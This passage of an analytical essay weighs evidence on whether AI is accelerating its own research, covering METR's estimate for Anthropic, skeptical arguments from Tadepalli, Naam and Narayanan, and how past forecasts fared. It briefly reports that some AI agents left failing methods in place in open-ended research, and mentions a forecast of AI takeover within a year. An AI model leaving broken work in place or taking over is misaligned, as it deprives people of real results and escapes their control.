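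Tadepalli expects that compute for experiments mattered about as much as AI's help, and doubts that AI speeds up staff as much as they report. In Tadepalli's model, making every researcher seven times as fast is worth about as much as having fifty times as many researchers, so if AI did provide that speedup, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use current models instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same method, this implies an uplift of only about 1.3. That figure measures only the gain since GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's. Still, asking researchers to choose between AI and colleagues probably produces more careful answers than asking how many times faster they feel.

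Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose newest public models have caught up with those of its rivals even though its research automation looks less advanced than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research decided which company leads, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli acknowledges that its internal models may still be weaker.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam argues that as ideas get harder to find, a company needs exponentially more resources to keep progressing at the same pace, and that better AI may become one of those resources. Suppose that steady progress requires research effort to triple every year, while hiring and new chips only double it. AI then has to supply another factor of 1.5 each year. After three years, AI would be multiplying research effort by 3.4, but progress would still follow a straight trend line.

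Naam estimates that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that there are no signs of a runaway acceleration. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

Naam published this case in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. If AI alone permanently doubled the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the earlier formula for feedback below the threshold would put the loop at half the threshold strength, rather than a fifth or a tenth. Davidson adds that AI labour has roughly doubled the pace without hitting a compute bottleneck, which rules out the strictest versions of the bottleneck objection. Both replies depend on AI being the main cause of the acceleration.

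The loop's strength can also change. If Naam's estimate was right in September and the loop doubled in strength every year, it would become self-sustaining between early 2029 and early 2030. So his estimate is better evidence against an explosion in 2027 than against a later one.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as people found uses for them and organisations adapted. On this view, a more capable model doesn't change the economy until people use it, and some of what it needs to learn comes only from that use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

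Narayanan applied a similar argument to AI research after Anthropic published its automation figures in 2026. He argues that delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating every task is different from automating the whole process. Even an automated process may not produce faster progress. His main example is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. These teams release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

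He expects AI research to follow the same course, with AI taking over any work that people can specify as a task and people doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He also warns that if researchers all rely on similar models, their ideas may become too alike. In many sciences, he argues, individual researchers have become more productive while the field as a whole has slowed down. He thinks it is too early to know whether this will happen to AI companies.

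Amdahl's law weakens the argument about work between tasks. If that work makes up 5% of research, AI could still make the whole process up to 20 times as fast. METR's estimate is also direct evidence on whether progress is faster, because it measures how quickly models improve rather than how much work people delegate.

But that estimate covers mostly tasks with checkable answers. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that companies train models specifically for such tasks, so better scores don't show that AI has acquired the judgement it would need to direct its own improvement. In open-ended research projects, some agents left failing methods in place, which supports his concern.

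Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't stop an AI company from automating its own research, though it may reduce the revenue that pays for chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for forecasts of when AI will transform the economy than for forecasts of what the best model inside a company will be able to do.

### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that participants had underestimated how well AI would score on three benchmarks by June 2025. Experts had given the results probabilities of about 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters did worse. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 2% chance of all three happening, but a single mistake about the general pace of AI could explain all three underestimates.

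In an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, participants also underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute and publications, according to Open Philanthropy. For 2025, benchmark forecasts were instead too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group should not change their views much because of this. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that participants in a forecasting survey the same year underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half.

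| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks by June 2025 | Higher than most participants expected | Too low |
| Benchmarks in the Metaculus tournament | Higher than forecast | Too low |
| Compute and publications in the same tournament | Lower than forecast | Too high |
| Benchmarks for 2025 | Lower than forecast | Too high |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | About twice the forecast | Too low |
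| Time horizons in AI 2027 | 66% or 104% of the predicted pace | Too high or about right |
| Acceleration in 2026 of 1.15 to 1.3 | METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2 | Probably too low |
| Less than a 4% chance of AI making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | Estimated at 1.7 | Probably too low |

The AI 2027 result has two values because the chart its forecasters first published contained an error. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace predicted in that chart, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a trajectory from their actual model.

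Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt forecast AI would make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, it has added between two and five times as much speed as Greenblatt expected. But METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3, the top of his range. Tadepalli's reading of the OpenAI survey implies that AI makes progress just 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, which would put Greenblatt's forecast slightly too high, though Tadepalli thinks the true figure is somewhat higher than the survey implies.

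The less-than-4% forecast came from the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, so Lifland and colleagues were surprised even though they already expected fast progress. Mowshowitz thinks people should have been less surprised. Weeks before METR published its estimate, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Earlier dates or wider ranges

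METR's estimate led many people to revise their forecasts. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

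How much a forecaster should revise after a surprising measurement depends on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose a forecaster has 80% confidence in a slow model of automation, under which an acceleration this large has a 4% chance, and 20% confidence in a fast model, under which it has a 40% chance. If the measurement is certainly right, confidence in the fast model rises from 20% to 71%. If METR had a 15% chance of reporting such an acceleration even when none that large had occurred, confidence in the fast model rises only to 40%.

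The recent misses should also count as roughly one miss, because Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project and METR's own staff were all surprised by the same acceleration at Anthropic. A forecaster who moves dates earlier because of that acceleration should also take into account that Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Tadepalli considers people's revisions suspiciously one-sided.

A broader panel would be a useful check on the people who publish their revisions most prominently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports new forecasts for AGI and METR's time horizons from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It came out in June, five months before METR's estimate, so repeating the survey would show how far the estimate changed opinion outside the small group that follows AI research most closely.

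Consistent errors in one direction justify moving the central date, while errors in both directions mainly justify a wider range. METR's estimate is direct evidence about the automation of AI research and gives good reason to move that date earlier, though by less than if several companies had shown the same acceleration. For superintelligence and its effects on society, there is a stronger case for giving early dates more probability while keeping late ones in the range, because those forecasts also depend on data from other fields, physical limits and how people respond. An acceleration at one AI company provides little evidence about any of these.
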